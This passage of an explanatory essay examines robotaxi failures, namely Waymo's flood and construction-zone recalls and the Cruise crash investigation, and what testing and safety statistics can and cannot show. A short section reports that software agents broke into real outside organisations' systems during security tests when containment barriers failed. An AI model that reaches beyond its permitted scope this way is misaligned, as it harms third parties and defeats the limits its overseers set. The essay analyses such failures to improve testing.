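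Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and cut the mobile network as well as the power, so a successful test of the update would not provide that proof.

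### Floodwater and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going. The flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but injured no one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 units of its driving system because they might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

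The car had noticed the hazard, so the error was most likely in the rule, or in whatever learned policy served in its place. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank. It's also possible that the car underestimated the depth.

An advance test could have included a flooded road. The defect involves two conditions, deep water and a higher-speed road, so a test set that covered every pair of conditions would have included this combination if the testers had listed both. They would also have needed to decide how deep the water must be before the car has to stop.

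Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict its cars' operating domain. On the day of the event, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A company can do this within hours, without retraining or rewriting anything. But a car that still encounters deep water, perhaps because a forecast was wrong, may behave as before. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

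Waymo's other recall that spring concerned freeway construction zones. On 11 April, one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 units.

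In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures, so their model of the world was wrong. For the Bay Area, the report says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a ranking error, like the fault in the cargo drone's priority rule. Self-driving cars usually use trained networks to recognise signs and cones, but the report does not state which parts of Waymo's system were learned. The remedy addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

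Construction zones are common and often announced in advance, so testers could have included them. They would also have needed tests in which the software had to rank a zone against another hazard. If the ranking caused the Bay Area fault, repeating the Phoenix cases after the first repair would not have been enough to reveal it. Thirteen cars entered construction zones, but on only three days, so counting them as thirteen independent events would be misleading.

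### Software agents on real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that software agents had broken into the computer systems of real outside organisations during security tests. The barriers meant to keep the agents away from such systems had failed. An agent estimates what it is permitted to do, as the drone estimates its range, and it can be wrong about where a test ends. Testers therefore have to test the barriers before they test the agent.

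### What case reports leave out

These cases came to public attention because somebody was hurt, traffic stopped or a company had to file a recall. Many other failures may have ended harmlessly and gone unreported. Four cases from two companies can show that certain errors happen, but not which kind is most common or whether scripted parts fail more often than learned ones.

The companies also control most of the evidence. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe GM's. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators whom Cruise had briefed. They left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers, and Exponent's technical report is public only with parts blacked out.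 Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

Early explanations can also be wrong about the mechanism. The law firm's report quotes notes from a Cruise meeting the morning after the crash, where an employee proposed to explain the pull-over by saying that remote staff had classed the accident as a minor collision. But the taxi started to pull over 0.05 seconds after it stopped, and the staff connected only during that manoeuvre, so their assessment could not have caused it.

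It is fairer to ask whether a broader and simpler test would have caught a fault than whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Hindsight makes that sequence look easier to foresee than it was. Once investigators know that the Nissan threw the pedestrian into the next lane, each step seems to lead to the next. Cruise staff took the opposite view and described tracking her through such an event as an "insane hypothetical". A test with a dummy under the Cruise car would have caught the fault, however the dummy got there, and so would a test with every traffic light in a city off.

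### Faults that a good record can hide

Waymo's record and these investigations mostly concern different events, so they do not contradict each other. Delaying a fire engine does not count as a crash. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, which excludes freeway construction zones, and its five locations do not include San Antonio. The reported 82% reduction in injury crashes could therefore be accurate even with all three of Waymo's faults present.

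Even a fault that injures people can be too rare to noticeably change the average injury rate. Cruise estimated that the collision detection fault could cause between 0.01 and 0.1 dangerous collisions per million miles. If each caused an injury, they would add at most 0.1 to an injury crash rate that is 3.77 for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. The fault would be easier to see among serious injuries, where the human rate is 0.21. At the upper estimate, the fault could cause nearly half as many serious-injury crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes.

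According to the law firm's report, Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles before the first pedestrian injury involving one of them, in October 2023. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every three million miles, so an average driver would have had about an 18% chance of covering five million miles without injuring one. Cruise's record before the crash was therefore weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers around pedestrians, and it provided no evidence about what the cars would do after hitting one.
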